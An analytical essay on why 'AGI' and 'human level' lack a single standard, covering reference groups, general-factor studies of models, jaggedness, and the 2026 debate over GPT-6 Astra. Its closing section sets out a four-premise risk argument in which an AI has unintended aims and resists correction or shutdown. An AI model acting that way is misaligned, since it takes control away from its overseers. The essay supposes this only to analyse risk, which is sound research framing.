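Suppose examiners give a system ten professional tasks, such as preparing a tax return, drafting a will and planning a course of physiotherapy. It does better on each task than 95 percent of all adults, but better than only 40 percent of the people who do that work for a living. Both figures can be true because few adults practice any one profession.

The system passes all ten tasks, each from a different field, if the standard is the median adult, but none if the standard is the median practitioner in that field. A typical accountant would beat it at the tax return but is a layperson in the other nine fields, so the system would beat her at nine of the ten tasks. A typical lawyer or physiotherapist would likewise beat it only at the task from their own field.

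The score of zero comes from comparing the system with ten different people at once. No human could pass that test either, since nobody is as good as the median practitioner in ten professions. This is an odd reading of "human level", but the natural one for an employer, who would hire an accountant for the tax return and a lawyer for the will.

Comparing a machine with one person is closer to how people normally judge each other's intelligence. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, as summarized by Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, would judge machines by the same kind of evidence. Their three tiers of evidence are, from lowest to highest, basic literacy and adequate conversation; expert performance, including PhD-level problem solving in several fields; and revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. They think leading language models already meet the lower two, and they don't require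 AGI to exceed human abilities.

Published definitions also disagree about the ten-task system. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult, who would be a layperson in most of these fields, so the system passes. Morris and colleagues require Competent AGI to match the median skilled adult, and the system falls short because it reaches only the 40th percentile. The table applies each definition's comparison group to the ten tasks, although some of the definitions were meant for other kinds of tests.

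| Definition | People in the comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Passes |
| Burnell and colleagues, median | Adults with at least upper secondary education | Passes |
| Burnell and colleagues, 99th percentile | Adults with at least upper secondary education | Fails |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | The median skilled adult | Fails |
| Ngo's t-AGI | Most experts in each field | Fails |
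| The AI Impacts survey | Human workers, on quality and cost | Fails |
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans" | Unclear |
| Amodei's powerful AI | Nobel Prize winners | Fails |

The 40 percent figure also depends on whom the examiners count as skilled. If they include people who have done their own taxes for years, the system moves up the ranking, perhaps past the median.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds a similar split over real systems. It checks whether five kinds of definition support the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on levels of ability, psychological tests or skill acquisition did not, and the economic ones required evidence about jobs that was missing. A single researcher chose and scored the definitions, and the evidence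 dates from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts may be out of date.

### Tasks, tools, time and cost

The choice of tasks is at least as open as the choice of people. Morris, Dan Altman and colleagues (2026) consider several kinds of task list in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. A list of mental abilities usually has about ten to twenty broad entries. For job skills, an American database has 232 work activities and a European one has about 14,000 skills. Researchers could also list what customers ask AI to do, but this would probably overstate the AI's ability, because people stop asking for things it does badly. A system could easily pass most tasks on one list and fail most on another.

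Tools complicate the comparison further. Krakauer likens testing a modern model without its tools to testing literate people without letting them write. Giving people and machines the same tools is fairer, but the tools help some people more than others. A search engine helps a layperson draft a will much more than it helps a lawyer. If examiners allowed search engines, the system in the example might no longer beat 95 percent of adults, but its rank among lawyers would hardly change.

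An AI system can also meet a price limit in one profession and not in another. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how its staff use AI agents, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) adds that each researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day. If both figures describe a typical researcher, one working day of an agent cost about $420. That is far less than an AI researcher earns in a day, but more than most receptionists earn. If an agent did both jobs well at that price, it would be cheaper than human workers, as the AI Impacts survey requires, only in the researcher's job.

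### The general factor in people

These choices would matter less if a machine's abilities improved together. A system that was good at tax returns would then be about as good at wills and physiotherapy, and examiners could test it on almost any ten tasks.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is why the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory has a general factor at the top. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this tendency to a single underlying ability, which he called g. In people, the average correlation between different mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means that scores on one test don't help predict scores on another and 1 means that they predict them perfectly.

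To find a general factor, statisticians can look for the weighted total of all the scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between test-takers. If there are k tests and every pair has the same correlation r, this total captures a share of

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If people's scores on five tests are uncorrelated, the first principal component explains 20 percent of the variance in scores. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, it explains 60 percent. Krakauer gives the usual range for people as 40 to 60 percent.

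Psychologists still disagree about why the correlations exist. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy. Others think that different tests draw on many of the same smaller skills, or that abilities help each other develop, as reading builds vocabulary. If they are right, g summarizes people's abilities but doesn't cause them. Either way, g is useful because it predicts how well people do at school and at work. Krakauer also reports that independently designed sets of tests produce general factors that correlate above 0.95. So for people, a single scale is a reasonable summary of mental ability, although it leaves out a lot.

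### The general factor across models

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in machines. They started with 3,862 language models from a public repository and removed near-copies until 591 remained. Their 12 tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialized knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor accounted for 66 percent of the differences between models.

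Machine abilities therefore seem to correlate more strongly than human ones. Part of the difference comes from the length of the tests. Half of them had 300 questions or more, too many for a person to answer without tiring, and longer tests give more consistent scores. But the average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63. Ilić and Gignac also had no tests of spatial ability, and similar tests correlate more. For this reason they declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence. They also left open whether it reflects intelligence or just achievement, meaning knowledge and skills that a model acquired in training.

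Krakauer examined how the pattern changed over time. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the possible scores were missing. Only 19 models had results on all five of his core tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Among those 19 models, the general factor accounted for 90 percent of the differences in scores.

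That figure is inflated because later models are better at nearly everything. A group of children aged five to fifteen would show a very strong general factor for the same reason. Krakauer corrected for this by comparing each model's score with the one its release date would predict. The average correlation fell to 0.71, and the general factor's share fell to 77 percent, which is what the formula above gives for five tests. This doesn't mean that his factor is stronger than the one Ilić and Gignac found, because their method separates out what only the knowledge and reading tests have in common.

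The "fall" in the title of Krakauer's paper is a drop in the general factor's share between two periods. The share was 92 percent among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77 percent among those from April to September 2024. He thinks developers had begun to specialize. That is plausible, but each period had only seven models. Scores had also risen a lot, and once most models get nearly all the arithmetic right, the remaining differences are partly luck.

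He also subtracts the general factor and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as evidence that models gain some abilities at the expense of others, but the subtraction makes negative correlations unavoidable. If a teacher measures each student's five marks from that student's own average, anyone above it in some subjects must be below it in others. With five tests that count about equally, the remaining correlations must average roughly −0.25, whatever the models are like. It is more informative that competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

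One factor also dominates in most other samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the differences among 156 models on ten benchmarks. However, Burnell, Hao and colleagues' *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), an older and smaller study, found three factors among 29 models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that one number per model predicts benchmark scores well. It also reports that a separate analysis of nearly the same data found a secondary pattern of strong programming but weak vision and mathematics, which is common in Claude models.

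The main factor may simply reflect model size. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, bigger models had higher general scores, with a correlation of 0.54. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) likewise predicts that the main component will be a proxy for model size. A bigger model trained on more text will be better at both law and chemistry, even if the two have little in common.

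### Why a general factor does not make a model general

A general factor describes differences between test-takers. It doesn't show what any one of them can do. Here are the scores, out of 100, of three imaginary models:

| Model | Law | Programming | Reading a map |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 2 |
| B | 85 | 70 | 3 |
| C | 90 | 80 | 4 |

Every pair of tests has a correlation of 1, so a single factor accounts for all the differences between the models' scores. Yet even the best model can hardly read a map. If all three models later got full marks on every test, there would be no differences left to explain and the factor would disappear, even though each model would be more general than before.

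Gignac and Szodorai have proposed using "AGI" for the correlations themselves. They argue that psychologists find general intelligence at every level of human ability, so AGI shouldn't mean a particular level either. This definition is consistent and makes AGI fairly easy to measure. But AGI would then be a property of a collection of models, and the three models in the table would have it.

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, offer a way to measure the generality of a single system. In their example, two agents take a test of 24 questions from six tasks, and each answers 15 correctly. Grouped by task, the results make the first agent look more general, because it gets something right in every task while the second fails two tasks completely. But when the questions are sorted by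 difficulty, the second agent is consistently good at easy questions and bad at hard ones, while the first misses every question in one subject, including the easy ones.

They define a fully general agent as one that solves everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond it. They measure capability by adding up an agent's success rates across all levels of difficulty, and generality by how sharply success drops off as difficulty increases. A system can therefore be very general but not very capable, like an assistant that can do a wide range of simple things and nothing else. On one test that involved continuing a series of letters, they found a person who was more general but less capable than a computer program.

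A definition based on question difficulty fits the ordinary meaning of "general" better than a statistical factor does, but someone has to decide how difficult each question is. If difficulty means how many people get a question wrong, examiners again have to choose which people to use as the standard. Counting the steps or memory that a solution needs avoids comparing machines with people, but the resulting scale does not define a human level.

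### Jagged profiles

A jagged profile is a mix of abilities far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. OpenAI's November report gives recent evidence of unevenness within one line of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent that involved launching them, and 25 percent that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures in between, including 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure.

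These figures don't show how close the model is to human level, because OpenAI doesn't give a human success rate for the same tasks. Code for serving models may be harder for everyone. Researchers also chose which tasks to hand over, and Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that changes in those choices may explain part of the improvement since March. In the same report, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer who had a model from 2024. So users can consider an agent more useful than a competent person even if it fails three-quarters of one kind of task.

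*Characterizing Model Jaggedness* measures how far a model's score on each task is from the human average, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the average on AIME, a mathematics competition, which puts it in roughly the top 3 percent. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles it was 1.02 below, in the bottom 16 percent. Gemini 3 Pro improved on both, to 2.29 and 0.47 above the average. The spread between the two results, which the paper calls the jaggedness index, fell from 1.50 to 0.91.

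The paper offers these numbers only as an illustration, but they also show how easily the reference group can change from one test to another. The mathematics comparison used experts, since AIME is a competition for strong high school students, while the puzzle comparison used a more ordinary group. Most adults would score close to zero on AIME. If they replaced the students, both models would presumably reach the method's maximum score of 3 in mathematics, and the index would be 2.0 for the older model and 1.3 for the newer one. Both would then look more jagged even though neither model had changed.

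People's abilities are uneven too. A good accountant may be unable to draw, for example. The paper therefore calls a model jagged only if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from that of people as a group. By this measure, a model that was equally bad at everything would not be jagged. The paper predicts that models will remain jagged, but says the unevenness may be temporary, because a sufficiently advanced system could teach itself the skills it lacks.

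### When the choices change the verdict

The unstated choices in "human level" affect some systems much more than others. The table shows how many of the ten professional tasks each of four imaginary systems would pass. The second row shows the system from the earlier example.

| System | Against the median adult | Against the median practitioner | Against a typical professional |
|---|---|---|---|
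| Beats 20% of adults and almost no practitioners on every task | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beats 95% of adults and 40% of practitioners on every task | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Beats 99% of practitioners on six tasks and 5% of adults on four | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Beats 99% of practitioners on every task | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The weakest system fails and the strongest passes whichever people the examiners choose, so an informal definition is good enough for both. Whether the system in the second row passes depends almost entirely on which people it is compared with.

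The jagged system passes six tasks in every column, so changing which people it is compared with makes no difference. Whether it counts as human-level depends on how many tasks it must pass. In 2023 Morris and colleagues graded a general system by the level it reaches on *most* tasks, and this system would do very well by that standard. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness*, by Morris and a different group of colleagues, describes AGI as a *floor* of ability with spikes rising above it. By that standard it would do very badly, because nearly every adult can beat it on four tasks.

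People who measure AGI have to choose which group of people to compare a system with and how many tasks it must pass. More careful testing can't show which choice is correct, and a different one would often be just as reasonable. This is a good reason to publish the results for each task and each group along with the verdict.

### What would show that there is one standard

A strong general factor would show that one scale describes machines fairly well, but it would not establish a single standard. People vary along any such scale, so someone would still have to decide where "human level" begins.

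Better evidence would come from several research teams that chose their tasks and reference groups independently and fixed the passing marks in advance. If nearly every new system then passed all of the tests or failed all of them, these choices would hardly matter. The teams would also have to show that the results held for work none of them had tested, including jobs that take months.

The strongest evidence for a single standard would be a sharp threshold. Suppose that systems below a certain score could learn only a few unfamiliar jobs, while those just above it could learn nearly all of them as well as the median practitioner. Human level would then be something researchers had discovered rather than a line they had chosen. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that evidence about abilities alone is unlikely to end the disagreement, because each definition contains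 a judgment about which achievements matter. A sharp threshold would end most of it anyway, since people with different judgments would conclude at about the same time that systems had reached human level.

The evidence so far suggests that "human level" does not name a single standard. If it did, a model should surpass ordinary adults before it surpasses experts, or at about the same time. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was well ahead of the average competitor in a difficult mathematics contest while still behind the average person at colored-grid puzzles.

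## Whether vagueness matters once systems come close

In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to the San Francisco Bay Area. Someone leaving Los Angeles can say "I'm driving to the Bay Area" and everyone knows which way to go. The phrase becomes unclear near the edge of the region. By the usual nine-county definition, the driver arrives around Gilroy, some 30 miles before San Jose, but a passenger who expected to see the bay would say they still had a long way to go.

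If only the boundary of "AGI" is vague, the term can be useful for decades while machines are far from that boundary, and then cause trouble without any change in its meaning. Disputes should grow as machines get closer, even if the concept is sound.

A less charitable explanation for the same disputes is that "AGI" may never have had a definite meaning, and people didn't notice while it was far away. One person might have meant a machine that could hold a job, another a fast learner, and a third a mind with its own goals. They had no reason to compare definitions when there was no system to apply them to.

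The two explanations make different predictions. If Irving is right, people who deny that a system is AGI should still agree that it is closer than the last one. Their arguments should also fade once machines are well past the border, just as people in downtown San Francisco don't wonder whether they have reached the Bay Area. If the concept is empty, people should disagree even about which systems are closer, and further progress should not reduce the disagreement.

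One weakness of the comparison is that a car arrives all at once, while a model's abilities can develop unevenly. Its mathematical ability can have reached or passed human level while its long-term memory is still far below it.

### What Brockman and Huang said

GPT-6 Astra is a good test case because the people arguing about it were mostly looking at the same results. At the launch briefing on September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might one day date the creation of AGI to this model. According to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide.

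Brockman was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, where he said that Astra, the model before it or the one after it would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He added that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognize as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all." Like someone near the edge of Irving's Bay Area, Brockman thinks he knows roughly where the border is but can't say which model crossed it.

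It is unclear what definition he had in mind. AGI Society finds none in his statement, but The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he used OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". He had been more specific in the spring. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes him as saying he was "70 to 80% there", and that AGI would still be jagged but able to do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer.

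Benchmark scores offer a rough check on the earlier description of a machine that can do almost anything on a computer. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 percent and took 75 minutes. Astra scored only 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests workflows with many steps. Unless people also fail many of these tasks, the scores look too low to fit that description.

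Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on September 6 that "AGI has arrived", credited Astra, and gave no definition. He had already announced AGI in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast. Jacobs (2026), in *“We've achieved AGI,” says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, explains that Fridman had proposed a definition, an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang thought this was already possible because Fridman hadn't said the company must last, but he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

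If AGI already existed in March, Astra did not bring it in September, so Huang had either changed what he meant by the word or was not using it very carefully. He also had a reason to be enthusiastic, since Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips that trained Astra and, according to The Next Web, invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Fortune (2026) reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked about this incentive within days. A financial interest doesn't make a claim false, but Huang offered little support for his, so readers had to rely mainly on his authority.

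### Astra and ARC-AGI-3

Much of the debate concerned ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's set of small games that come without instructions. In March 2026 the leading models scored below 1 percent on it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with an adapter for OpenAI's memory features.

The model and the kind of game were the same in both cases. With the standard harness, Astra could keep any notes it wrote, but it lost the rest of its reasoning between requests. The adapter preserved that reasoning, in a form ARC Prize could not read, and condensed long conversations. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's record scores depended on heavy prompt optimization, but the difference ARC Prize describes is in memory.

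ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning Astra did before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Extra reasoning made almost no difference with the adapter but a large difference with the standard harness, although a little reasoning there was worse than none. This suggests that Astra could work out the games easily enough and mainly had trouble retaining what it had worked out.

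For the human comparison, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used 51.7 percent fewer actions on average than the median person who finished the level, and it used fewer on 96 percent of levels.

ARC Prize had expected this measure to keep separating people from machines, because it thought that even a model that finished a game would need more trial and error than a person. Instead, leading models now tend either to fail to understand a game or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people do. Astra invented a compact notation to keep track of objects, rules and plans.

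The 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before small bonuses, so the same money would have bought nearly 1,500 human attempts. Anyone who thinks AGI has to be as cheap as a person could object on cost alone.

ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world often has neither. The foundation had already said when it launched the games, before any model did well at them, that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

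It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which Astra did not fully manage. That requirement is more debatable, because the human testers could remember their own reasoning.

### Older tests

AGI Society's report, which appeared a week after the launch, compares Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the previous 75 years. It relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for both Turing's game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers cannot explain from how they built it.

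AI systems are further from passing the tests that need a robot. The humanoid that Astra controlled in a laboratory kitchen collected coffee packets but did not make coffee. Astra could not have completed the robot college student test, because a degree takes years and the model came out in September.

Nilsson's employment test is somewhere in between. Astra scored 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, which is evidence of how well it does parts of jobs. An employer would also want to know whether it could do the whole job for months, and whether someone had to correct the other 40 percent.

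AGI Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model more capable than Astra had found the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. Although the discovery shows what OpenAI's systems can do, the only evidence it gives of Astra's abilities is the work of making the proof checkable.

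### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Marcus judged the claims against a bet he had made on December 30, 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and the two men agree that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if AI systems manage eight by the end of 2027, and Brundage gives $20,000 if they don't.

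Ten separate systems would not count under the rules. Developers may do some tailoring, because people also need to have seen films before they can write a good screenplay. Each task has a budget of roughly a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The judges have not ruled yet, so the last column below is based on published evidence.

| Task | Standard | Evidence so far |
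|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and know when to laugh | Ordinary adult | No reported trial |
| Answer searching questions about a new novel | Ordinary adult | No reported trial |
| Write accurate obituaries of newspaper quality | Ordinary adult | No reported trial |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Ordinary adult | Partly met: Astra learned ARC-AGI-3's small games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Expert | Unproven: a legal software firm praised Astra's work |
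| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Expert | Unproven: 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| Write a Pulitzer-caliber book | The very best | No reported trial |
| Write an Oscar-caliber screenplay | The very best | No reported trial |
| Make a Nobel-caliber discovery | The very best | Arguable: Navier–Stokes, by a different OpenAI model |
| Turn written proofs into computer-checkable ones | The very best | Partly met: Astra did it for Navier–Stokes |

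The evidence for legal briefs is thin. It comes from OpenAI, which quotes the firm Harvey as saying that Astra notices unsupported assumptions the way a discerning lawyer does. That is encouraging, but Harvey was an early tester, and the quotation doesn't cover how often the model invents a case. For the proofs, the test suggested in a later clarification of the bet requires a system to succeed on every one of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, so one proof, however difficult, would not be enough.

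Marcus's first reaction to Astra, quoted in gleem's forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, was that no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks, as far as he knew. The table gives a slightly different picture, because Astra has not clearly failed any of them either, and nobody seems to have run a proper trial for half of them. The evidence is about the original Astra, not the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

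Meeting the bet's terms works better as evidence for AGI than as a requirement. Only six of the tasks are at the level of ordinary adults or experts, so a system has to manage at least two of the hardest four to reach eight. Hardly anyone alive could do that and also write sound legal briefs and flawless software. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* says that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence. It also accuses Marcus of shifting the debate to these tasks after he helped write the definition based on a well-educated adult.

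The first complaint is fair. The second is weaker, because the bet came about ten months before that definition and Marcus did not invent the tasks to exclude Astra. But he has now endorsed two quite different standards, and a system could meet the easier one years before it meets the harder one.

### The case that AGI has arrived

Some people thought AGI had arrived long before Astra. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that language models had achieved the most important parts of AGI, and that people would one day recognize them as its first true examples despite their many flaws. Norvig added, in a post quoted in Decision Management Community's *Peter Norvig*, that AGI had arrived without being "solved". He compared it to computing in 1945, when the ENIAC became the first general-purpose computer, and to powered flight in 1903.

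He is right that the first example of something can be very poor. But ENIAC was already general in a strict sense, because with enough time and memory it could in principle carry out any calculation that a modern computer can. The models of 2023 could attempt almost anything that people can put into words, but no amount of extra time would have made them good at most of it. The dispute is about whether being able to attempt a task is enough.

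The history of flight fits Irving's comparison rather well, because people argued about which early machines counted as airplanes, but nobody disputes that a jumbo jet is one. The Smithsonian Institution, for example, spent decades insisting that a machine built by its former head, which had crashed into the Potomac, was the first airplane "capable" of flight.

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Nature comment by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) published seven months before Astra, also answers yes. Briefly's piece of the same title quotes some of their evidence. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges identified OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as human 73 percent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. Language models had also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped mathematicians prove theorems.

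They assume that humans have general intelligence, although no human is good at everything, and hold machines to a comparable standard. Finding something a model can't do therefore doesn't show that it lacks general intelligence, just as being unable to cook doesn't show that a mathematician lacks it. *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026) quotes their complaint about hypotheses that "retreat before each new success" and always predict failure just beyond what machines have achieved.

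The complaint is justified against anyone who invents a new requirement each time, but weaker against a critic who, like Marcus, wrote the requirements down beforehand.

*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", although the two phrases raise different expectations. An ordinary ten-year-old has general intelligence, but few people would say that AGI had arrived if a company built a machine with a ten-year-old's abilities, because they expect AGI to do most adult work.

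### The case that it has not

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply to the Nature comment in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that people who rely on benchmarks have quietly weakened the definition. Developers can train models for a known test, and those models may then do badly when the situation changes slightly. They add that language models lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up and correct their work.

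Some of these criticisms have become dated quickly. The reply plays down AI's mathematical results as recombinations of known techniques on sometimes obscure problems, but that is hard to say about Navier–Stokes. Astra also learned games it had never seen, which is the kind of novelty the critics asked for, though on a small scale. The worry about long tasks has held up better. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that Astra can work independently for about 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate, but for only about 70 minutes at 80 percent.

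Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that behavior is not enough, because different processes can produce the same output. They mention pigeons that learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including new photographs, but did not show flexible reasoning by doing so. The example is good but doesn't quite support their conclusion. It is an argument for broader tests, because we can find out what the pigeons lack by giving them a different task, without looking inside their heads.

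The critics' appeal to the original meaning of AGI has a similar problem. They cite Legg and Hutter as an authority, but Legg and Hutter defined intelligence by how well an agent achieves its goals and deliberately left out how it does so. The definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's 2006 book would support their case better, because it requires self-understanding and autonomous self-control. Learning a game is not much evidence of either.

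Toby Walsh makes a simpler objection. He told Information Age he was sure that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is very likely right, but Chen and colleagues could agree with him and still say that Astra has general intelligence.

### Disputes of fact and disputes of meaning

If both sides would still disagree after watching Astra attempt every task anyone could think of, their dispute is about meaning; otherwise, it is about facts.

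| Question | Kind of dispute | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does Astra fail at things an eight-year-old can do? | Fact | Giving both the same tasks |
| Does one such failure rule out AGI? | Meaning | A rule about how many weaknesses to allow |
| How long can Astra work before it goes wrong? | Fact | Longer trials |
| Is being right half the time good enough? | Meaning | A required success rate |
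| Does its skill at games carry over to open-ended work? | Fact | Trials in real workplaces |
| Does the adapter's memory count as Astra's own? | Meaning | A rule about harnesses |
| Does it matter how Astra gets its answers? | Meaning | A choice between judging behavior and judging mechanism |

Disputes of fact are the ones worth having because their answers would be useful even to people who never use the term AGI. A company considering giving Astra a week of unsupervised work needs to know how often Astra makes mistakes. But most public argument in September was about whether to apply the term, and more testing can't answer that until someone chooses the rules for applying it.

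Marcus raised the most important question of fact in his first reaction to Astra. He called it a genuine advance and said the key unknown was how robust its new abilities were. He predicted that it would do best where answers are easy to check and would have trouble with open-ended tasks.

Marcus and ARC Prize both declined to call Astra AGI but saw it as a real step forward, so they seem to agree with Brockman that AI is moving toward AGI. Almost everyone also agrees that Deep Blue was not AGI. This agreement supports Irving, because people could hardly agree about such cases if the word meant nothing.

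Even so, the disputed border is very wide. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think models crossed it by 2023, Huang has put the crossing in both March and September 2026, and Marcus's bet requires AI to do things hardly any human can do. People who disagreed only about where the Bay Area begins would not be this far apart. Some of these people are measuring different things, as the less charitable explanation would lead us to expect.

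Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney accepts a similar explanation. She told Information Age that she doesn't believe Astra has achieved AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Strictly speaking, this is a reason to give no verdict, and it would apply equally to later models.

Huxiu argues instead that the dispute over whether Astra is AGI shows that AGI has not arrived, because a model that had really crossed the threshold would have ended the dispute. But people can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed even after it has, just as they can argue about whether they have reached the Bay Area after crossing the county line. The dispute shows only that Astra is not so far past the threshold that everyone agrees it has crossed it.

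### Judging claims by fixed criteria

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026), J. E. Aguilera Briones doubts that better machines will end the argument over how to define AGI. The paper draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who thought that competent users will disagree indefinitely about some concepts, such as those of art and politics, because these concepts mix description with approval. It proposes a procedure for deciding whether a given definition of AGI is fit to settle a public claim, but does not offer another definition.

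The first step of the procedure is to identify what a definition counts as an achievement, such as finished tasks, replaced workers or quickly learned skills. The next is to identify what the definition leaves unstated, including which people are the standard and under what conditions. An assessor then rates the definition on five criteria, using ranks rather than exact measurements. A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who profits from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it, and who may change the definition later.

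Huang's claim in September would hardly pass the procedure's first step, because he gave no definition and the procedure scores only definitions clear enough for a reader to tell what they measure. Marcus made much the same objection within hours, without using a framework. Forrester quotes his reply that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

Huang's claim in March does better, because he accepted Fridman's definition. That definition requires an economic achievement, building a company worth more than a billion dollars. It doesn't specify how long the company must keep that value or how much people may help. Huang decided that the company need not last, so he was revising the standard as he made the claim. The firm he runs benefits from a positive verdict, and nobody was appointed to certify one. The definition's main strength is that outsiders could in principle check whether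 an AI had built such a company, but Huang described only what he thought was possible.

The audit would therefore reject the March claim as it stood, without showing that AGI had not arrived.

The audit would have been less decisive if Brockman had made a better claim, such as that Astra is AGI by ARC Prize's definition, which requires a system to be able to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. That definition would do well in the audit because an outside organization wrote it before Astra existed and tested the model itself. But the games cover only a small part of "any skill", and someone would still have to choose between the two harnesses. Another definition could do just as well in the audit and give a different answer about Astra.

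Aguilera Briones doesn't claim otherwise. He wants to make such disagreements easier to see and trace, mainly for governments deciding whether to adopt someone else's definition. He also admits that the criteria reflect his own view of what public decisions require, and that nobody has yet checked whether different assessors would give the same ratings.

The procedure would have helped most before September 3. OpenAI could have named the definition it meant to use, the harness, the required success rate and an outside judge before anyone knew how Astra would score. Once the results were out, anyone could pick the definition that gave the answer they wanted.

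## What alignment research needs from the definition

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and to find ways to notice and limit the harm when a system pursues something else. Their arguments are often about AGI, but they use only parts of the informal definition, and none requires a machine to be exactly as capable as a person.

### The risk argument, premise by premise

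The basic argument that AGI could be dangerous has four premises:

1. The system plans well enough to reach difficult goals.
2. It can act on its plans in many domains.
3. It has aims that its makers did not intend.
4. It can resist when people try to correct it or switch it off.

If all four premises are true, the system may achieve its aims at people's expense. The table shows what each premise requires. Autonomy here means continuing to act without a person approving each step.

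| Premise | Generality | Performance level | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans well | No | High | No |
| Acts in many domains | Yes | Enough to succeed in each | Yes |
| Has unintended aims | No | Low is enough | Some |
| Resists correction | Enough to cover the ways people could stop it | Higher than its overseers and safeguards can handle | Yes |

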